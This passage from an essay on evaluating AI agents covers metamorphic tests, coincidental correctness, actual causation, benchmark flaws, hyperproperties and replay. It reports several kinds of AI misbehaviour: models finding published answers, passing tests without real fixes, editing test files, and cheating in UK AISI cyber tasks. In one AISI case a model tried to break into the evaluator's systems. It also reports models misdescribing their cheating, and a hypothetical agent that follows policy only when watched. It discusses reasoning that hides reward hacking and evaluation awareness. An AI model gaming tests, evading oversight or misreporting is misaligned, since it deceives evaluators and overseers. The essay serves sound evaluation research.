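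A rule like this, which says how outputs should change when inputs change, is called a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 of them for language tasks and used 36 in about 560,000 tests of three models. Gupta adapts the idea to agents by comparing end states instead of wording, so that an agent may take a different path if it reaches an equivalent result. The airline could use these relations:

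- If the bookings change places on the list, the agent should still cancel the same one.
- If the two booking numbers are swapped between the flights, the agent should cancel the other number.
- If the price of R2 changes, the refund should stay the same.

A metamorphic relation is a hyperproperty, since it takes at least two runs to violate it. Satisfying the relation doesn't mean either run is right. An agent that refuses every request passes the reordered-list test, so the airline still needs its ordinary outcome check. The relation also has to suit the request. If the customer asks to cancel "the first one on my list", reordering the list should change the result.

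### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Mathematics problems offer another place to look for coincidental success, because models usually write out their steps. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, that they had trained by rewarding correct final answers. Annotators sorted the flaws they found in its correct solutions into six categories:

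| Flaw | Example | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Suddenly writing x = 1003 after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
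| Irrelevant error | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

In one problem, a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model undid six single steps instead of six rounds, so it went back only two rounds. Its answer of (−7, −1) was still correct, because two rounds return every point to where it started. The same method would have given a wrong answer, (−7, 3), for four rounds, but a correct one for nine.

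Miracle Steps may come from memory. When the researchers made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This is only a correlation. But a model that had memorized an answer would pass every repetition of that problem, so the evaluator would have to change the numbers in the problem to detect it.

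Mang and colleagues then rewarded the derivation instead of the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scoring guide for each problem, and a smaller model used it to score every solution from 0 to 10. After the model was trained on these scores, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed solutions. On problems from the AIME, a competition for school students, the share with at least one correct and properly derived solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

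These counts come from Gemini's judgments, and in a comparison with human labels, people considered 24% of the solutions it flagged to be sound. The human labels also show a smaller improvement, with 152 of 403 correct solutions (38%) labeled as flawed under the old reward and 153 of 457 (33%) under the new one. The training seems to have mainly added sound solutions, while the number of flawed ones stayed about the same.

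Correct solutions from stronger models were flawed less often. On 32 problems, people found flaws in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct solutions and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose these problems because Qwen's correct solutions to them were all flawed, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower. Some of the flaws in o4-mini's solutions may just be steps it left out of very short explanations.

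*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports much higher rates from 10,734 reasoning traces. The reasoning was flawed in 50% of correct answers from Mistral-7B, 55% from Llama-3-8B and 69% from Qwen-2.5-7B. These models were small and already old by 2026. In one example, a model finds 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, and writes that the result is 12. The product is actually 16, so the two mistakes cancel out.

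Three language models judged each step, giving 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for a partly flawed one and 0 for a wrong one. Advani classed a solution as flawed if its average was below 0.8. One wrong step makes a four-step solution flawed (0.75) but not a five-step one (0.8). A ten-step solution could contain a fatal error and still score 0.9. The 50–69% range thus measures how often the tested models wrote poor steps, and it's unclear how many of the answers were right by coincidence.

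The mathematics study has a similar problem. One of its flawed solutions derived the answer correctly and then made a mistake while double-checking it. Dividing by x without first ruling out 0 is careless, but the method works whenever x isn't 0. Both studies also judge written reasoning, which may not be what produced the answer. Having the model solve altered versions of the same problems would test more directly whether it got the answer by luck.

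### Reliable under which conditions?

One might object that a method isn't lucky if it keeps working. If picking the first booking has succeeded 300 times in a row, it looks reliable, even if a careful employee wouldn't do the job that way.

The objection is right if the conditions never change. If the airline's software always put the flight the customer meant at the top of the list, picking the first booking would be a sensible shortcut. But suppose the software lists the earliest flight first, and 95% of customers want to cancel their earliest flight. The agent is right 95% of the time, but wrong for every customer who wants to cancel a later one. If the airline starts sorting bookings by price, the agent's success rate could fall sharply even though nobody has changed the agent. Abou Assi and colleagues give the same reason to worry about coincidental correctness in software, since an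 unrelated change can expose an existing defect.

So the success rate needs to be reported with the test conditions. "Passed 300 times with the Boston flight first" is a much weaker claim than "passed 300 times with the bookings in random order".

Every method fails under some conditions. An agent that looks up both bookings will cancel the wrong flight if the database lists the wrong destination, so a critic could call its usual success lucky too. The contract's precondition gives a less arbitrary range of conditions for judging the agent, because Hoare's triple covers every initial state that satisfies the precondition. The airline can reasonably make accurate flight data a precondition, but it has no reason to require that the Boston flight come first. An agent that depends on the order therefore violates the contract, even if the test never changes the order.

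## Whether the agent caused the outcome

In Run F, the airline's own scheduled job cancels R1 and refunds the card before the agent's call arrives. The simplest way to detect this is to run the task again with an agent that does nothing. If that run passes too, passing this task is not evidence that an agent cancelled anything.

Running the check on the initial state catches some vacuous checks, but it wouldn't help here because R1 is active at the start and the check correctly fails. The do-nothing agent has to stay in place as long as a real agent would, so that the job has time to run.

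### An agent that does nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one, so an agent that does nothing passes.

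The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of these impossible tasks, since passing them all would have given it at least 38%. But it wasn't necessarily worse than the do-nothing agent. If it passed half of them, it got 19 percentage points from those and another 16 from tasks that needed a change, where the do-nothing agent gets none. Reporting scores for the two groups separately would show this. The benchmark could also require a reply that explains the refusal, so that an empty response would fail.

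These figures describe τ-bench in 2025 and come from a wider audit in which Zhu and colleagues applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, which means that a run should pass if and only if the agent did the task. Seven had flaws in task validity, which means that an agent should be able to do the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. All ten had gaps in how they reported results. τ-bench's acceptance of empty responses is a failure of task validity, because an agent can leave the database alone without knowing the ticket rules. In WebArena, a language model judge also accepted empty replies as correct on tasks whose expected answer was "N/A".

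### The but-for test

Lawyers use a similar comparison called the but-for test, which says that an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened but for the act. The test gives the right answer for Run A, where R1 would have stayed active without the agent, and for Run F, where the agent made no difference.

Whether the agent caused the outcome can depend on which alternative its action is compared with. Suppose an agent properly refuses to change a non-refundable ticket. The database ends up the same as if the agent had done nothing, but different from how it would be if the agent had given in to the customer. An evaluator checking whether a pass shows any skill needs the first comparison, while an airline worried about pushy customers may care more about the second.

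The but-for test does worse on a slightly different version of Run F, in which the agent's call arrives a moment before the job. The agent cancels R1, leaving nothing for the job to cancel. The job would have cancelled R1 without the agent, so the agent again doesn't count as a cause under the but-for test, even though it cancelled the booking.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses the same problem with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was perfect too, so the bottle would have shattered without her throw.

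### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition of actual cause meant to handle such cases. It starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for how each depends on the others. Five variables are enough for the airline, each equal to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no":

- A: the agent calls the cancellation tool.
- J: the airline's job runs.
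- CA: the agent's call cancels R1.
- CJ: the job cancels R1.
- R: R1 ends up cancelled.

A and J are both 1 whichever comes first. The order changes two of the equations:

```
        Job first (Run F)       Agent first
CA  =   A and not CJ            A
CJ  =   J                       J and not CA
R   =   CA or CJ                CA or CJ
```

In Halpern's 2015 version, an event X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

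1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they keep the values they actually had, changing X prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. This excludes causes with idle parts, such as "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" as the cause of a fire.

The second condition is the but-for test with some of the actual facts held fixed. When the agent acts first, the job cancels nothing, so CJ is 0. If we hold CJ at 0 and remove the agent's call, CA becomes 0 and R1 stays active, so the call is a cause.

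| | Job first (Run F) | Agent first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | CA = 0, CJ = 1, R = 1 | CA = 1, CJ = 0, R = 1 |
| Remove the agent's call | R = 1 | R = 1 |
| Remove the call and hold CJ at its actual value | R = 1 | R = 0 |
| Is the agent's call a cause? | No | Yes |
| Is the job a cause? | Yes | No |

The second row shows the plain but-for test, which gives the same result for both orders. In Run F, the agent's call is not a cause, whichever variables are held fixed, because the job has already cancelled R1.

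The answer also depends on the model. Without CA and CJ, the only equation left is "R = A or J", which is the same for both orders. Under the 2015 version, the two events together are then a cause, but neither is a cause by itself. Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim is true only relative to a model and consider this a feature. Whoever builds the airline's model must therefore already know who changed the booking, which the example database doesn't record.

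Holding CJ at 0 also requires an odd scenario, in which the job runs, finds R1 active and leaves it alone. Allowing such scenarios can make almost anything a cause. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. But suppose the model has a variable for "the train took the left track" and we hold it at "no". Then the train never arrives without the flip, so the flip becomes a cause of its arrival. The same problem would arise if an agent chose between two equivalent cancellation tools.

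Halpern responds by excluding scenarios that are less normal than what actually happened, such as a train that doesn't take the left track when the switch points left. But a job that ignores an active booking seems abnormal too, so the rule may also exclude cases it should keep. Earlier versions of the definition let us suppose that the job hadn't run, but this led to other strange results, such as a bodyguard who "causes" a man's survival by putting an antidote in coffee that nobody had poisoned.

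In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) counts twelve distinct formal definitions of actual causation, one equivalent to Halpern's latest. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right. He does prove that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of his and Pearl's definition, so the choice among the three matters mainly when a backup would have produced the outcome anyway or when there was more than one sufficient cause.

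### Degrees of responsibility

An agent that was the only thing standing between the customer and a missed refund seems to matter more than one with a backup. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. If an event is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. If the event isn't a cause, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters has responsibility 1. When the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so each has 1/6.

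The agent's cancellation in Run A has responsibility 1, and in Run F the degree is 0. If the agent acts just before the backup job, the degree is 1/2, because one fact would have to change (the job would have to be absent) for the outcome to depend on the agent. With two backup jobs, the degree would drop to 1/3 even though the agent did nothing differently. The degree therefore measures how much the outcome depended on the agent, not how well the agent worked.

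Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent knew or should have known. If the agent had reason to think there was an even chance of a job right behind it, its degree of blame for the cancellation would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2, or 0.75. Both measures leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives open to it, which matter to moral responsibility.

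### Causes in programs and traces

A log may contain thousands of actions, which makes it hard to write a causal model by hand. In *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015) start from the log of several interacting programs that have violated a security rule. They first look for a minimal part of the log that is enough on its own to reproduce the violation. Then they remove the actions that only allowed a program to continue.

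In the paper's example, a user asks three notaries whether a server's key is genuine and accepts the majority answer. All three lie, and an attacker gets into the user's account. The user's program waits for all three replies, so it would have stalled if any one had been missing. But two lies make a majority, so the attack would have succeeded whatever the third notary said. The method finds three separate causes, each with a different pair of lying notaries.

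Datta and colleagues also stress that breaking the rules is different from causing the harm. In the film *Flight*, a pilot breaks the rules by drinking and taking cocaine before a flight, but the plane goes into a dive because the maintenance staff hadn't replaced a worn part. Similarly, if an agent's run breaks a rule and fails its outcome check, the violation may not have caused the failure.

Their formal language has no branches or loops. But an AI agent chooses its next step based on everything it has seen, so removing one action from its log could change all the later ones.

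A more modest method needs only the rule and a trace of the run. When a hardware design violates a rule, a model checker returns a trace of an example violation, which can be long. Chockler describes a tool in IBM's RuleBase system that puts red dots on the values in the trace that caused the rule to fail. The tool approximates this set of values in one pass over the trace because computing it exactly is slow.

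For the identity rule and Run D, the exact method would put dots on two values at the first step, "cancel" being true and "verified" being false. Changing either one would satisfy the rule. The successful check at the third step gets no dot because the trace would still break the rule without it. The dots show how the trace broke the rule, but not why the agent made the call when it did.

Chockler applies the same idea to rules that pass. Suppose a confirmation must follow every refund, and the agent sends three confirmations after one refund. Removing any one of them leaves the rule satisfied, so none is a but-for cause. Under the original definition, each is still a cause, with responsibility 1/3. Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* that most work on causes in traces uses only the but-for test, and so misses causes that had a backup.

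### Causing it in the intended way

An agent can be the undoubted cause of an outcome and still not have done what the test was for. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, looked for such cases in late 2025. It searched the logs of its past agent evaluations with a tool based on a language model, and people confirmed each successful case:

| Benchmark | What the agent did | How often |
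| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) | Found a published answer or walkthrough | GPT-5 three times, o3 once |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Consulted a later version of the code, which contained the fix | o3 on two tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Passed the tests without a general fix | o4-mini on five tasks |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks) | Produced the required effect on a server without exploiting the vulnerability under test | At least five models |

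These counts are small, but the tool may have missed cases, and the number of attempts per model varied on Cybench and CVE-Bench. Several models found loopholes in the same CVE-Bench tasks, which suggests that the tasks were as much the problem as any one model.

An agent that did nothing would presumably have failed all of these tasks, and nobody else would have submitted the secret string or disrupted the server. The agent therefore passes every causal test described so far. But these tests don't show whether a particular skill produced the result, which is what the evaluator wanted to know.

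For CVE-Bench, an evaluator could repeat the task on a server without the vulnerability. If the agent still produces the effect, it didn't need the vulnerability. But this is another but-for test with the same weakness, because an agent might exploit the vulnerability when it's there and find another way in when it isn't. The evaluator still has to check which route the agent took in the original run.

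The benchmark also has to check for the right evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that one CVE-Bench check accepted a sign that could appear even when the attack had failed, which inflated measured success by 32.5%.

Unsuccessful attempts at unintended solutions were much more common. On SWE-bench Verified, five models edited test files, o4-mini most often. The benchmark restores those files before grading, so the edits couldn't have caused a pass. Like the drunk pilot, a model that edited the tests and then passed had broken a rule without that being the reason for the result. (METR's definition of cheating, which requires that the exploit improve the score, already includes this causal test.)

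*On deviant causal chains* (2009) quotes a more extreme example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the outcome he wanted, but he never chose to let go.

Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* discusses another case, in which a gunman shoots at a man and misses, but the noise startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man. Unlike the climber, who did nothing on purpose, the gunman at least meant to fire.

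An airline agent could end up in the gunman's position. Suppose its call to cancel booking R1 fails, and the error message triggers a recovery program that happens to cancel the booking. The agent's call caused the intended cancellation, but not in the intended way. An evaluator who saw only the goal, the call and the end state would assume the call had worked as intended.

The climber's and the gunman's outcomes came about in ways they hadn't planned. In CAISI's cases, by contrast, an agent that looks for a published answer and submits it may have done what it set out to do and departed only from the evaluator's plan.

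Davidson thought it hopeless to specify the "right way" for an intention to cause an action, and Keil agrees. Keil compares deviant causal chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effects only in that nobody wanted them. Requiring events to follow the plan exactly would exclude too much, since events always depart a little from the plan.

Evaluators have an easier task, because they can decide which routes to an outcome count and write them down. For example, "Solve the puzzle without consulting published solutions" is a good rule. But it is another specification, and its author may not have thought of every unwanted route.

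### What would have happened in another run

Suppose the airline has a full log with the author of every change, and it shows that the agent cancelled R1 a minute before the run ended. Now imagine two versions of the airline. In the first, a job would have cancelled R1 that evening if the agent hadn't, while the second has no such job. The trace is the same in both, but only in the second would R1 still be active tomorrow without the agent. The agent's degree of responsibility for R1 being cancelled tomorrow is 1/2 in the first version and 1 in the second.

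No test of the trace can get both answers right, for the same reason that no end-state check can distinguish Run D from Run A. The log can show who cancelled the booking, but not what would have happened otherwise, because that depends on runs that never took place.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of requirements that involve several runs. It models a system as the set T of all its possible traces. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it if every trace in T is also in P. A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable systems, and the system satisfies it if T itself is in H. For example, "the average response time over all runs is at most one second" is a hyperproperty. A single slow run doesn't violate it, because other runs may be fast enough to offset the slow one.

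Their main example is non-interference, a rule about secrets. It requires that the commands of users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. For a deterministic system, this means that

for every t in T there is a t′ in T with no secret inputs and low(t′) = low(t)

where low(t) is everything in t that a low-clearance user can see.

Suppose airline staff can secretly mark a customer as a fraud suspect. In one run, the agent asks a marked customer to wait. This reveals nothing if the agent also asks unmarked customers in the same situation to wait. If it asks only marked customers, the customer can work out that they are marked. The marked customer's trace is identical in both cases, so checking whether the agent revealed the mark also requires a trace of an unmarked customer in the same situation.

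The do-nothing test has the same form, with the agent's actions as the secret input and the state of the booking as the visible output. If deleting the agent's actions never changes the booking, the agent satisfies non-interference. This is desirable for a secret input, but a booking agent's actions are supposed to affect the booking. Deleting the actions changes nothing in Run F or in the version where the agent acts first, so this comparison has the same weakness as the but-for test.

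Hyperproperties also differ from trace properties in that a system can lose them when some of its possible runs are removed. For example, a program might output 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing at random. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so knowing which outputs are possible reveals nothing about the secret. If the program is then restricted to always output the secret, it keeps every trace property, because all its remaining runs were already possible, but it reveals the secret every time. An evaluator who makes an agent less random after testing it therefore has to repeat any test that compares runs.

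### Comparing runs and constructing missing ones

A monitor for a hyperproperty has to observe several runs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three ways it might receive them: a fixed number in parallel, one after another up to a known limit, or one after another without limit.

Some rules are easy to monitor even without a limit. If all runs must agree on some value at every step, the monitor can store the first run and compare each new one with it. A single disagreement shows that the rule has been violated, whatever happens in later runs. To help a programmer find the source of such a disagreement, Coenen and colleagues extend Halpern's definition of causality to sets of traces. An earlier tool highlighted only values that appear in the rule, so it could miss a cause outside the rule, such as a secret input.

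Rules of the form "for every run there is another run such that …" are much harder to check. A run without a partner may still get one later, and even if every run so far has a partner, the next one may not. If the number of runs is unlimited, a monitor that only watches often can never reach a verdict.

Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, get around this by letting the monitor construct the missing runs. One of their examples is a rule that every run must look to the public like some run that started in a public state. They give the monitor a generator, a function that produces at least all the system's possible runs from public states. If none of the constructed runs matches the observed one, no real run from a public state does either, and the monitor can report a violation. If one matches, the result is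 inconclusive, because the generator may also produce runs that the system can't.

The airline could build a generator for the run without the agent, which is also the inaction baseline that researchers use for side effects. From the initial state, it would produce every end state that the airline's jobs and customers could bring about on their own. If R1 is active in all of them, the agent caused the cancellation. If R1 is cancelled in some, the airline learns only that R1 might have been cancelled anyway. These conclusions depend on the generator being accurate. If it left out the scheduled job, the airline would wrongly credit the agent with the outcome of Run F.

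### Replaying from a saved state

In a test environment, an evaluator can produce some of the missing runs by saving the state at some point, changing one thing, and continuing from there.

The simplest version replays the agent's recorded actions with one removed. This shows how the environment responds, but not how the agent would have responded. Suppose we remove the lookups from Run A and replay everything else. The recording still contains the call to cancel R1, so the booking is cancelled and the lookups seem unnecessary. But a lookup doesn't change the database. It matters only because the agent uses the result to choose its next action. To test that effect, we have to let the agent continue from the saved state and make its own choices.

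Agents are partly random, though, so one continuation shows only one possible outcome. With many continuations, the evaluator can estimate success rates. If the agent cancels the right flight in 90% of replays with the lookups and 60% without them, the lookups raise the success rate from this state by 30 percentage points.

That still doesn't show whether the original run needed the lookups. Suppose there are 100 sets of random numbers, each of which determines what the agent would do both with the lookups and without them. The agent succeeds with the lookups in 90 sets and fails without them in 40. Between 30 and 40 sets must then belong to both groups, so the lookups made the difference in 33% to 44% of the 90 successes. More replays would make the two success rates more precise, but wouldn't show where in that range the true share lies.

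An evaluator who controls the model could save its random numbers and reuse them, which can reproduce the original run exactly if everything else is the same. But once the agent sees something different, the same numbers apply to a different set of options. It's debatable whether the result is what would have happened or just another sample.

The environment must also return to its earlier condition. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks evaluators to clear everything left from previous tasks and to freeze the environment when they release a benchmark. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics chips, left correct answers in memory where agents could read them. OSWorld relied on live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's measured performance in that section by 28 percentage points. If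 a website changes between the original run and a replay, the results may differ for that reason rather than because of anything the evaluator did.

Timing also matters in a replay. If the evaluator replays Run F and the airline's job starts a second later than before, the agent may cancel R1 before the job does, which didn't happen in the original run. To study the original, the evaluator has to make the job start at the time recorded in the log.

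None of this is possible on the live system after the fact. The airline can't take back an email or clear a customer's memory of a conversation, and somebody may have bought the seat. It can copy the database and replay the run against simulated customers, but the result depends on how closely they match the real ones. For a question as simple as who cancelled R1, it's easier and more reliable to have the database record who made each change.

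## Whether the agent acted for the right reasons

If the airline's database recorded the author of every change, it would expose Run F but not Run G. The agent in Run G makes the same calls as the one in Run A, but it would have skipped the identity check if it had believed nobody would read the log.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. Kant points out that this doesn't show that the shopkeeper acts on a principle of honesty, because fair prices are also good for business, and a shopkeeper who cared only about profit would charge the same.

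People use the word "reason" for three different things in such cases. The table adds some invented detail to Kant's example:

| | Calculating shopkeeper | Agent in Run G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated reason (what he or it says) | "I don't cheat customers" | "I need to protect your account" |
| Deciding factor (what made the difference this time) | Other customers might hear about it | Somebody might read the log |
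| Disposition (the general pattern) | Charges fair prices when cheating could cost him trade | Follows the policy when it expects a reader |

The stated reason could be word for word the same in Runs A and G. An evaluator has to know what the agent would have done without a factor to tell whether it was the deciding one. A disposition covers many runs, and the same deciding factor can fit several dispositions. For example, an agent that checks identity because its instructions say so may be disposed to follow all its instructions, or only those that don't slow the customer down.

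This applies even if a language model has no motives like a shopkeeper's. "The agent believes nobody reads the log" can simply mean that something in the agent's input suggests nobody reads it, and that this changes what the agent does.

### The argument from identical behavior

Suppose an evaluator tests two agents, f and g, on a set of inputs T. An input x is everything an agent has received up to some point, and f(x) is what agent f does next.

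1. For every x in T, f(x) = g(x).
2. A behavioral check is a function of what an agent does on the inputs in T.
3. Therefore every behavioral check gives f and g the same verdict.

The argument about runs with the same endpoints had this form too. (Real agents are partly random, so f(x) is really a set of probabilities. Two agents with the same probabilities can get different verdicts, but only by chance.)

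Premise 2 is a definition, so the natural objection is to premise 1. If any two agents differ on some input, the evaluator can tell them apart by adding that input to the tests. Reordering the list of bookings, for example, exposed the agent that always picked the first one. The argument shows only that a fixed set of tests can't tell every pair apart, so the evaluator has to guess which conditions to vary.

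This reply doesn't work if the agent behaves differently when it believes nobody is testing it. The agent in Run G checks identity on every input it takes for a test. To expose it, the evaluator needs a test that the agent mistakes for real work, not more tests of the usual kind.

An agent that checks customers' identities only when it recognizes a test is hard, but not impossible, to expose. Suppose an airline's agent fails to recognize 5% of the tests and skips the identity check in all of those. The airline should then expect 15 skipped checks in 300 tests. If the agent fails to recognize only 0.1% of them, it has a 74% chance of passing all 300.

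Models don't yet seem to recognize tests very well. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which UK AISI asked models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. At either rate, an agent that misbehaved whenever it failed to recognize a test would still often give itself away.

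A more cautious agent would misbehave only when it had positive evidence of real use. To test such an agent, the evaluator could copy the inputs of real customers exactly, so that the agent could not distinguish the test from real use and would have to treat them alike. This is feasible for a single message, but a long run is harder to copy because the simulated customer and every tool have to keep responding convincingly.

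It can be hard to establish what an agent believed about its situation, even after the fact. UK AISI investigated a case in which an agent took real-world actions during a controlled evaluation, but couldn't determine how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

### Asking the agent

The easiest way to learn an agent's reasons is to ask it. UK AISI tried this in a July 2026 study of cheating by five models on cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the model has to break into a simulated computer system, within set limits, and find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden there. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules, and that takes a shortcut to the goal that the task shouldn't permit. The definition doesn't require deceptive intent and, unlike METR's, includes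 failed attempts.

Another language model monitored each run by reading its full reasoning and actions. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much cheating it missed. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. That is reasonable as long as the missed cases outnumber the remaining false alarms.

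The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model had 475 runs. All but the first count in the table follow from the percentages:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Share of 475 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
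| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI thinks the details of each model's training matter more.

When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but called it allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. A wrong answer isn't necessarily a lie, because the model may not have classed the action as cheating, or it may have no access to what decided its action when it later generates an explanation.

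The most serious case came to light differently, through a security alert. AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model set off the alert when it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

Run G would be even harder to judge by interviewing the agent. If the agent says "I checked the customer's identity", an evaluator can compare that with the log. But if the airline asks whether the agent would have skipped the check if nobody were reading the log, there is no record to check the answer against, because that run never happened.

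### Reading the written reasoning

Most leading models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text can influence the action. It is sometimes very revealing. In one of AISI's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether using a certain programming interface would break the rules, and then chose a different prohibited action. An evaluator who saw only the actions couldn't have known that the model had considered the rules at all.

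OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. AISI's results don't contradict this, but they show that the reasoning is often missing or uninformative. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorized action in 40% of its cheating cases. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of cases, because the model determines when to write any. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

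Finding an admission of cheating in an agent's reasoning is much stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol cheats in 12.6% of its runs, 40% of those cheating runs show no sign of it in the reasoning, and honest runs never look suspicious. Discarding every run with suspicious reasoning would lower the cheating rate to 5.5% among the remaining runs, which is still far too high to certify any one of them.

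The reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studied two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, which reduces its need to reveal its steps, and controlling what its written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better, and models with certain changes in architecture, were better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make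 models monitorable were weakening in its pre-release tests.

Penalizing bad reasons when they appear in a model's reasoning may teach the model to hide them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a result from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, based on a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning itself. During training, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Results like this are behind METR's warning that fewer visible faults could be a worse sign.

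Training can also make a model's reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages models to keep as much information as possible about their output in their reasoning. The method largely restored monitorability in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. It also made the behavior of ordinary models easier to predict on three safety benchmarks.

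An agent's stated reasoning can help an evaluator predict its next action. But even reasoning that predicts an action well may not describe what caused it, just as a mathematical solution can reach the right answer through steps that don't justify it.

### Changing one thing at a time

An evaluator can test a stated reason by removing it. Suppose the agent writes that it checks identity because the policy requires it. The airline runs the task many times with that line of the policy and many times without it. If the agent checks less often without the line, the policy mattered. If it checks just as often, the policy wasn't necessary, although it may still have been one of two reasons that were each enough. (The two rock throwers caused the same difficulty for the but-for test.)

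*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers biased the inputs by reordering the answer options. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option that the bias favored, but their explanations never mentioned the order. In another case, researchers told a model that the answer was 4, and it worked backwards to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4.

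*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such unstated factors. One language model reads a few inputs and suggests factors that might influence the decisions of the model under test. For each factor, the system creates two versions of each input that differ only in that factor, and compares the tested model's decisions. It flags the factor if the effect is statistically significant and the tested model cites the factor in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

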